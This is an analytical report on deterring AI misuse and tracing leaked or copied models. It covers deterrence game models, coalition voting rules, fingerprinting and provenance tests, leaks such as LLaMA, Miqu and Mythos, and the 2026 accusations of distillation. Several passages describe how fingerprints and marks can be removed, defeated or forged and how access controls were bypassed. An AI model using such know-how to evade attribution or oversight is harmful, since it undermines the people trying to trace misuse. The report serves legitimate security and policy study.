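In the model, adding a more destructive sanction cannot weaken deterrence, because whatever the evidence, the government either responds as before or switches to something that hurts the culprit more. This gives some support to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against devastating non-nuclear attacks, including cyberattacks. It also seems to favour adding sabotage to the sanctions available against a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed MAIM, argues that states can already threaten such projects with cyberattacks, and that a carefully maintained regime could discourage dangerous projects without escalation.

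But the model ends after the defender retaliates, so it cannot be used to test that claim about escalation. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an essay in The National Interest, Baliga and his co-authors describe how retaliation might escalate. Iranian hackers steal American fighter-jet plans through a server in China, and the United States retaliates against Chinese military networks. China causes blackouts in Washington in which several people die, and an American missile strike then kills two dozen Chinese programmers. A stronger sanction would make such a sequence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence aimed at slowing AI development raises the risk of escalation, but points out that a race to AGI raises it too.

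The model also leaves out legitimacy. It includes the defender's loss from punishing an innocent actor, but not whether allies, courts or the public accept the punishment. If a government is 90% sure because of intelligence it cannot publish, other countries could see its retaliation as unprovoked aggression. Baliga and colleagues note that they cannot account for the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

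### Advertising the power to retaliate

A government may also try to deter attacks by announcing how hard it could hit back. Other states can rarely check such claims, because cyber weapons usually exploit flaws the target doesn't know about, and a demonstration would reveal the flaw. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that may be strong or weak and can freely claim to be either. A single possible attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate.

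An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), proves that the defender cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium, because it would sometimes gain by lying if attackers believed its claims. But partly truthful claims can help. In one example, a strong defender always says it is strong and a weak one sometimes says so too, which reduces the probability of an attack from 77.2% to 71.5%.

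The paper's formulas give an attack probability of about 87% when the defender claims strength, but only 41% when it admits weakness. The attacker has little reason to hold back against a defender that has claimed strength, because that defender will retaliate whatever the evidence. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only when the evidence suggests an attack, which makes holding back worthwhile.

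In another example, the claims raise the probability of an attack from 26.0% to 72.9%, yet the defender is slightly better off, by about a hundredth of the harm an attack does to it. It retaliates by mistake less often, and more of the attacks come when it is strong and gains most from retaliating. Both examples assume very poor evidence, which gives false alarms 45% to 50% of the time when nobody has attacked. Other equilibria may also exist for the same numbers.

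Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) propose in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* that a state commit to a rule for choosing costly signals, such as military exercises, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The state would remain free to decide whether to fight. This can make war less likely when leaders would suffer little political damage from backing down, but the defender in their model always knows who has challenged it.

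### When a coalition has to vote

If several states enforced an AI agreement together, they would have to decide jointly whether the evidence justifies retaliation. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition in which each member votes according to its own imperfect evidence and its willingness to retaliate. The coalition retaliates if the votes reach a fixed threshold.

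Aambø compares seven ways of weighting the votes of four members, using 14 sets of assumptions about their accuracy. Equal votes do best on average at separating real attacks from false ones, and letting one member decide alone does worst. To choose a threshold, Aambø takes the chance of retaliation when the accused has attacked and subtracts the chance when it has not. This difference is the cutoff in Baliga and colleagues' model, so the rule that maximises it also deters the most attacks.

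The table applies Aambø's formula to one of the 14 cases, in which each member votes to retaliate after 75% of real attacks and 10% of the time when the accused is innocent.

| Votes needed | Retaliation if guilty | Retaliation if innocent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 65 |
| 2 of 4 | 94.9% | 5.2% | 90 |
| 3 of 4 | 73.8% | 0.4% | 73 |
| 4 of 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% | 32 |

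Two votes are usually best in the other cases too. If we exclude one case in which members do little better than guess, the two-vote rule leads on average to retaliation after 92% of real attacks and against 12% of innocent actors. Requiring unanimity, as NATO does for joint decisions, protects the innocent almost completely, but in the case shown it would let more than two-thirds of attackers go unpunished.

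Aambø assumes that members judge independently but acknowledges that this is unrealistic. Allies share intelligence, so one forged clue could mislead all four members. Requiring more votes would then give less protection than the table shows.

The two-vote rule also looks worse when there are many suspects. Suppose the coalition votes on an actor whose chance of being guilty, before members consider their evidence, is only one in ten. With the accuracy in the table, about a third of retaliations under the two-vote rule would hit an innocent actor, compared with about 4% under a three-vote rule. A coalition that greatly fears punishing the wrong actor might therefore require three votes, even though this weakens deterrence.

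## Experiments on tracing a model to its origin

Formal models of deterrence take the strength of the evidence as given. Researchers have measured that strength for one kind of evidence, the resemblance between two AI models.

An investigator who has a suspicious model's file, as in the posted-file case, can compare its weights with those of known models. If the model runs on somebody else's server, the investigator can only send it questions and study the answers. Records of where a model came from are often missing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed.

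### Comparing weights

A developer who trains a model from scratch first fills it with random numbers, which training then adjusts. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from the same random numbers.

The test relies on the fact that the order of the computing units within each layer of a language model is arbitrary. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, comparing either their weights or how strongly they respond to the same inputs. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the units without reordering them. If the models started from separate random weights, the pairing is random. The test measures how closely the order of the paired units agrees and combines the results from all the layers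 into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. Every related pair had a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated, so similar training is not enough to cause a false match.

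The exact p-values are valid only if nobody has deliberately rearranged the weights. For cases where somebody might have, Zhu and colleagues designed another test, which first works out which units in the two models correspond. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all the related pairs from 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained single layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test showed which layers Meta had kept.

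Other methods summarise the weights in a short fingerprint. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes a fingerprint with two parts. A coarse measure of the size of the patterns in the weights helps to tell model families apart, and a finer measure of the patterns' direction is for close relatives. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 base models in about two minutes on a laptop. When they tested it on 13 altered models with eight candidate parents, it ranked the right parent first every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

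This is a small trial. A tool with a false-positive rate of 2.8% would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 107 independent comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir read their result as "no errors at this scale". They consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so the tool gives no verdict in doubtful cases.

### Comparing answers

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave the wrong name or developer, including a Microsoft model that answered "GPT-4". The paper's method asks a model eight carefully chosen questions and passes the answers to a classifier, which picked the right model out of 42 known versions more than 95% of the time.

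Finding the parent of an altered model is harder than recognising a known one. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to rank the possible parents of 22 models. The true parent ranked first for only five models and in the top three for 11.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test designed specifically to detect whether one model was derived from another. The test prompts the suspect model and its possible parent with the same random fragments of text and counts how often both continue with the same token. Unrelated models often produce the same token too, so the test also compares the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. The result counts as a match only if the suspect's tokens match the possible parent's significantly more often than they match those of any control.

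Nikolić and colleagues evaluated this test on two collections with over 600 models in total. With 3,000 fragments per model, 90–95% of the declared matches were right, and the test found 80–90% of the true parents. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. In the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the declared matches were right when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. Two unrelated programming models, for example, can look like parent and child if all the controls are general-purpose chatbots.

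Using more fragments does not remove this problem. In the same collection, increasing the number from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of true parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test also detects weaker resemblances unrelated to ancestry.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) borrows an idea from scholars who work out which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for inherited variants. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer, one that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the original gave 39 of the 40 wrong answers, and an unrelated model gave 10.

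Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models; 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs matched, Stemma found 88% of the related pairs. Four earlier methods, including LLMmap and Nikolić and colleagues' test, found between 7% and 19%. Much of this gap arose because the researchers had to format the questions differently for different models. When they used the same plain format throughout, the best earlier method found 82% and Stemma found 90%.

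In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), researchers tried to identify models from one-word answers. They repeatedly asked 165 models, in four languages, for such things as a random number between 1 and 100. From the pattern of answers, they could assign a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. They also used the answers to verify a model's identity. When they set the threshold so that the rates of false matches and missed matches were equal, both were 7.3%.

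### Planted marks

A developer can also plant a mark in a model before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues describe a method in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it the beginning of the string and sees whether it produces the rest. This requires only queries and can also work on models fine-tuned from the marked one. An unrelated model is very unlikely to complete the string correctly.

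Planted marks could, in principle, identify which copy of a model was leaked, which natural fingerprints can't do. Before the leak, Company A would have had to put a different mark in each of the four copies it licensed. Even if the mark identified the copy, a thief could have taken it from the licensed firm.

Text watermarking is a different technique, in which the company that runs a model slightly biases the model's choice of words so that software can later detect the bias. This can help identify a piece of text, but it doesn't suit open-weight models, because the bias comes from how the company runs the model, not from the weights. A model can learn to write watermarked text by itself, but Zhu and colleagues cite research in which the learned watermark did not hold up well under further fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have also defeated some natural fingerprints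 that researchers had thought robust.

### What happens when somebody alters the model

Fine-tuning usually leaves enough of the original weights for a comparison to succeed, as it did for the model with 750 billion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning more easily affects tests based on outputs. The method in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of image and speech generators, usually traced lightly altered image generators to their base model but rarely did so after heavy fine-tuning for a new style.

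Merging combines the weights of several parent models into roughly a weighted average, so an investigator whose list of candidates includes the parents can estimate each one's share. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated shares of 37%, 35% and 29% for a model whose creator had published them as 36%, 34% and 30%. The estimates can be misleading if a parent is missing from the list. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out one model's true parent but included earlier ancestors, the calculation attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent.

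Compressing a model often means storing the same weights with less precision, which does little to hide their origin. On a scale where identical weights score 1, one compressed model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model. However, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot fully read some compressed formats, and it may be unable to distinguish a heavily compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

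Distillation is the hardest case for weight comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' test classifies the original and distilled models as independent because their weights were randomly initialised separately. Their outputs may still show a connection. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. For four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

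Sun and colleagues then trained copies of one base model on the answers of two different models. The classifier told the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time, so each had taken on a distinct style from its training text. The researchers also trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations. The classifier had earlier told models from these two families apart 96.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 59.8% after this training, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

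A shared style is therefore some evidence of distillation, but it could also mean that two developers used the same data, or that one of them collected ChatGPT's answers from public websites. The result also depends on which models the classifier was trained to recognize, because it can only choose among those. When Sun and colleagues left the chatbot Grok out of the training, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's.

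### One test and 500 possible parents

Suppose investigators can only query a suspect model, and 500 known models could be its parent. They test each candidate with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one candidate is the true parent, the other 499 will produce about five false matches on average, and the chance of no false matches is less than 1%. If the test finds the true parent 88% of the time, as Stemma did at this error rate, any given match has a 15% chance of being right. This comes from the earlier formula, L / (L + n − 1), with L = 88 and n = 500.

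When statisticians run many tests, they demand stronger evidence from each one to limit the risk of a false match. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false match below 5% over 500 tests, investigators would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% in each.

Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, a refinement that sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by that number minus one, and so on. This gives the same overall protection but misses fewer real matches. They also start by picking the most similar model, so they make one decision about the best candidate instead of a separate decision about each.

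With a stricter threshold, investigators also miss more true parents. The table gives rough estimates of how many, based on Stemma's result at 1% and the assumption that the scores of related and unrelated models follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate per test | Chance of finding the true parent | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 5 | 15% |
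| 0.1% | 66% | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 41% | 0.05 | 89% |

With the full correction, a match would be fairly trustworthy, but investigators would miss the true parent more often than they found it. They would also depend on an error rate that is very hard to check. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, far too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

Ranking the candidates by similarity helps because the true parent usually has one of the highest scores. In Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, the true parent was the most similar model in 93% and 89% of cases. But some model always ranks first, even when the true parent isn't among the candidates.

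Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test all the candidates together. Their method checks whether the candidates differ in their similarity to the suspect by more than chance would explain. If they do, it moves the most similar one to a set of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when it finds no such difference. They drew on 455 models to make lists of up to 100 candidates. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average.

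The researchers also tested lists with no true ancestor. Older methods, which judge each candidate separately, identified false parents more often as the list grew, while the joint test's error rate stayed fairly stable. Longer lists still made the joint test somewhat less accurate when there was at most one true ancestor, because they were more likely to include a similar model, such as another from the same family.

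If investigators have the weights, correcting for 500 tests makes almost no difference, because a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷ is still negligible after they multiply it by 500. But many of the matches may be real. If the suspect and 40 of the candidates all descend from Llama 2, Zhu and colleagues' test should flag all 40. The test does not distinguish the suspect's parent from a model that shares an ancestor with it, so it cannot show which of the 40 is the parent.

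### What a match proves

A match shows which model a file descends from, but not who altered, stole or released it. In some cases it can narrow the search. If one of the licensed firms had fine-tuned its copy of Company A's model, the posted file might resemble the fine-tuned version more closely than the original, and investigators could concentrate on people with access to that version.

The comparison also requires Company A's weights. If these are private, the government has to get them from Company A or a licensed firm, both of which are suspects, or rely on a test that one of them runs.

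If a test finds no match, that does not clear anyone either, because the culprit might have distilled the model or altered it too much for the test to detect. The experiments also used much smaller models than the one in the posted file. Most had 14 billion weights or fewer, while a terabyte can hold about 500 billion at two bytes each. Weight comparison will probably work at that size, since Zhu and colleagues' test gave clear results on the few 70-billion-weight models they tried. The error rates of query-based tests could differ.

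Researchers who build these tests advise against treating a match as proof of wrongdoing. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from another. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the only basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommend checking them against development records, licences and other technical evidence. These checks are especially important in public disputes over copying, and when someone may have forged a fingerprint to frame a rival.

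## Leaked and anonymous models: how their sources were found

In publicly known leaks, clues about who posted the file have mostly come from access records, marks that companies had planted, and company statements.

### NovelAI, 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures with AI. Anlatan, the company that runs it, launched the image generator in October 2022, and by the end of November copies of the model and some of the company's private code were circulating online. A takedown notice in the public archive of GitHub (2022), a code-sharing site, shows how far Anlatan had got in tracing them. The notice was about a user whose project linked to the leaked files and included part of Anlatan's server software. Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. The notice also listed 23 copies of the project made by other users, and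 gave the infringer's contact information as "N/a".

Anlatan had identified an account, but apparently not the person behind it. Identifying the account was enough to ask GitHub to remove the files. The account's user may also have had nothing to do with the original leak. According to Anlatan, the user never had permission to see the private code, so a list of authorised people would not have included them. Nobody appears to have publicly named whoever first took the files.

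The leaked model was NovelAI's first, according to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide to a later version. NovelAI itself published the weights of its first anime model when the model was long out of date, in August 2024 according to the company's file history.

NovelAI had built this model on Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Stable Diffusion had reportedly leaked too, on the anonymous message board 4chan in August 2022, before its official release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* lists the organisations that developed Stable Diffusion but no suspected leaker.

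### LLaMA, 2023

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta made the offer on 24 February 2023 and the models leaked a week later. Analytics India Magazine reported in *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* that a 4chan user called "llamanon" had posted a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers.

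Some people suspected a Meta employee of the leak. In *Loose Lips*, Al-Sibai thought the leaker was more likely someone Meta had given early access.

The leaker had left a clue in the torrent: one file contained a working link to Meta's own servers, apparently the link that Meta had sent to the leaker. An independent AI researcher, shawwn, told The Verge that he found it because his download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. He told other people about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours.

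He assumed that Meta had given each approved applicant a separate link and could find the leaker by checking this one against its list. Analytics India Magazine described the clue as a unique code for tracking down leakers, which may be the same thing. If he was right, Meta could have known whose link it was almost immediately. But that applicant might not have been the leaker, since they might have forwarded the link to a colleague or somebody might have broken into their email. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether it identified the leaker.

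Meta concentrated on removing copies by filing takedown requests. It also defended its decision to share the model with researchers, saying that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Shutting off the link achieved little, because shawwn spent 90 minutes that same night copying the models to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, then announced the new address to his followers. Meta could easily have identified shawwn, who acted openly and gave an interview about it, but the first distributor was anonymous.

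Within two weeks of the leak, 4chan users had altered LLaMA to make extremist chatbots, according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology. Outsiders did not know exactly how the users had trained the chatbots.

In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley demanded that Meta explain the leak of its LLaMA model. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent a leak and how it had tracked the model since. The number of approved researchers matters for attribution as well as for security because it was roughly the number of suspects. The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science, and some experts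 called the letter a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*.

### Miqu, 2024

When the next model leaked, the public did not know at first who had made it. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model performed unusually well, coming close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark.

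People soon suspected the French company Mistral. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantized", meaning a compressed Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes three theories about who had released it. Mistral might have leaked it deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models with little explanation, or one of its employees or customers might have leaked it.

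Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the matter within days. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. He did not explain how Mistral knew. The watermark may have identified the customer, but the customer could also have confessed.

Comparing weights might have misled an outside investigator. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so comparing it with public models would probably have pointed to Llama 2. To link the file to Mistral by its weights, the investigator would have needed Mistral's private copy.

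Users debated the watermark on the leaked model's page, in a discussion called *Might consider attribution*. One asked whether the leaker had compressed the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already compressed. People had already converted the file back to a format suitable for further training.

Mensch started that discussion himself. He suggested that the poster might credit Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files or publicly name the employee or the customer. The employee may have been punished privately, but observers would have learned that Mistral could trace a leak without seeing any punishment for it. The expected penalty for leaking depends on both the chance of being traced and the severity of the punishment.

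### Mythos, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave access only to about 40 large organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was located online.

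These people could use Mythos, but there is no public evidence that they obtained its weights. Anthropic could cut off their access, and any logs of their requests could help identify them. Neither would be possible if they ran the model from their own copy of the weights.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's system. The group had been using the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. This suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic had not detected the group on its own.

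David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 organisations had probably been able to use Mythos, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He said that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence that China had access, and the group's success shows only that others could have got in too.

A leaked password or key can make the list of suspects much longer. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had put a private key in a GitHub repository. The repository showed who had exposed the key, but for two months anyone on the internet who found it could have sent requests to xAI's unreleased models.

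### Thefts of code, but not of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed, but hackers have taken other valuable files. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. According to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Thieves who want to sell stolen files have to advertise them, which gives investigators a name to start from, although connecting that name to real people may be hard.

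A leak can also be an accident, with no thief to identify. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, by packaging the software incorrectly, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The files did not include the Claude models' weights.

The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and a company that discovered the theft might not announce it.

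### Guessing who made an anonymous model

AI companies sometimes test new models in public anonymously. Developers try to guess who made the model, and the company usually has a commercial reason to reveal the answer later, so these tests offer a rare chance to check guesses against the truth.

On 11 March 2026 a model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Many people suspected that it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) describes the evidence. In its replies, the model was described as Chinese and its training data as ending in May 2025, the same date given by DeepSeek's own chatbot. Its advertised size, one trillion weights, and the amount of text it could handle at once matched rumours about DeepSeek's next model, V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer,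 thought its style of reasoning was probably the strongest clue, because that is hard to disguise.

A week after Hunter Alpha appeared, the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that it was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro model. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* adds that the Xiaomi team was led by Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher who had seen first-hand how DeepSeek developed its R1 model. Her experience might explain some of the resemblance, though nobody has shown that it does.

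Most of the clues were weak, with a low likelihood ratio, because they would have fitted several companies. For example, other Chinese developers could also have trained a large model on data up to May 2025. Observers gave the clues too much weight because they were already expecting a release from DeepSeek, the usual suspect.

Umur Ozkul, who tested Hunter Alpha by looking for differences from DeepSeek's existing models, correctly concluded before Xiaomi's announcement that it was probably not DeepSeek V4. It handled tokens differently and seemed to have a different architecture. Ruling out one suspect can be much easier than identifying the developer responsible, and it may be enough to avoid punishing the wrong one.

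The suspicions about miqu were more accurate. People correctly guessed that Mistral had made the model, partly because its prompt format was a more specific clue, but they couldn't tell who had leaked it. Another anonymous model, Pony Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter in February 2026, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI claimed it five days later. These cases are far too few to estimate how often such guesses are right.

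OpenRouter presumably knew who had supplied Hunter Alpha, or at least which account had, but it did not answer Reuters' questions. A government that could demand OpenRouter's records might have found out in a day, without analysing the model. But someone releasing a dangerous model would have more reason than Xiaomi to lie to the host, and would be unlikely to claim credit a week later, as Xiaomi did.

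### From a list of people to a culprit

The more people have legitimate access to a model, the more likely a leak is and the harder it is to trace. If each person with access has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 0.4% with 40 people and about 18% with 2,000. Investigators would also have 2,000 suspects instead of 40.

An access list alone gives investigators a place to start. The table continues this invented example, with 40 companies that each give 50 employees access. In the example, all the remaining suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and investigators also have a separate clue, such as the leaker's writing style, with a likelihood ratio of 20.

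| What investigators have | Suspects left | Confidence in the true culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Access list only | 2,000 | 1% |
| A mark that identifies the company | 50 | 29% |
| The mark, and logs showing that five employees copied the file | 5 | 83% |

Mistral's watermark may have worked like the mark in the second row. It could have led Mistral to the customer, which would then have had to find the employee. But a customer that expects to lose its contract or share the blame may not look very hard.

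Meta's links apparently identified individual applicants, which is more useful. Suppose one leaked copy in ten carries a mark belonging to someone other than the leaker, perhaps because the copy was stolen from its intended recipient. If everyone is equally likely to leak a copy or to have one stolen, investigators who find a mark can be 90% sure that the person it identifies is the leaker, whether 20 people have copies or 2,000. Adding suspects does not reduce accuracy in this favourable case, but it depends on the leaker failing to remove the mark. LLaMA's leaker could have removed it by deleting one small file, whereas a mark in the weights would be harder to find.

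Logs can identify a user even if nobody has marked the model. They are the natural place to start in a case like Mythos, where the model stayed on a company's servers, but they cover only monitored systems. The official list of 40 organisations would not have been enough to find the Discord group, which got access through a contractor.

A confession can be the quickest way to find a model's source, and it can reveal things that no log contains, such as motive. However, the developers of miqu and Hunter Alpha, who explained where those models came from, could gain publicity by claiming a good model. The people who leaked the weights of NovelAI's model, LLaMA and miqu don't seem to have come forward publicly. Claims of responsibility also need checking, because a hacker may exaggerate a theft to sell the files or gain a reputation.

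### Why the public record is misleading

Solved cases are probably over-represented among publicly known leaks. If companies solved 30% of leaks, and the public learned of 80% of the solved ones but only 20% of the rest, about 63% of publicly known leaks would be solved cases, more than twice the true rate. Covert thefts are especially likely to be missing, since a thief who keeps the weights private leaves no public file to investigate.

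The known leakers also seem to have taken few precautions. One left a personal download link in the torrent, and another may have chosen a name that hinted at the model's maker. They were sharing models that enthusiasts wanted to try, and may not have expected serious punishment. Someone releasing a model that could attack electricity grids would have more to fear and would probably be more careful.

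There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company may identify a leaker and never say so. Meta may have known for years who leaked LLaMA. Keeping quiet can protect a business relationship or avoid a lawsuit, but it also prevents potential leakers from learning from the case that they are likely to be caught.

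## Public accusations that one developer copied another

During 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese AI developers of distilling American models. The dispute was about how the developers had made their models, since nobody doubted who had made them. Outsiders can often measure the resemblance when a developer copies weights, but most of the evidence of distillation is in the customer records of the company whose model was distilled.

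### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so using the accounts would have broken its rules even if the companies never trained a model on the answers.

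Anthropic said it had identified each company with "high confidence", and described the following clues.

| Company | Exchanges | Clues linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers; shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
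| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

These clues differ in strength. Metadata that leads to a company's researchers is hard to explain innocently, unless somebody planted it. A shared payment method shows that one party controlled many accounts but doesn't identify that party. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker still, because rival developers often work on similar products at the same time.

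Anthropic did not publish the records. Its statement contains no account data or researchers' names, and the one prompt it includes is an approximation. Readers can therefore judge whether such evidence would be convincing, but not whether Anthropic had it. Publishing the records might have shown distillers what to change.

The accusations had some outside support. Anthropic said other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. When TechInformed covered Anthropic's statement, none of the three accused companies had replied publicly.

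### The US government's accusations

On 23 April the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agency heads a memo about distillation. As quoted by Asia Times, he blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In that phrase he identified a country but no company or sponsor. The next day, the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with other governments and sent a separate protest for delivery to Beijing, according to Aaj News' *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

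In July Kratsios made a more specific accusation. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports that he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture. Both claims could be true, because a developer can train a model with a new architecture on another model's answers. China's commerce ministry said the American threats had no factual or legal basis and promised "all necessary measures" in response to any that harmed Chinese interests.

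The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies listed the models and skills that each company had targeted. Z.AI, for example, had allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning.

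The agencies stated the companies' involvement as fact but wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction and offered awareness as an inference. Awareness is a much weaker charge than direction, since a government can know what a company is doing without ordering or funding it. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

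The advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's statement. Both describe how MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and the agencies cited industry reports about large networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have had their own secret intelligence, but where they relied on the companies' logs, any mistake in the logs would appear in both accounts.

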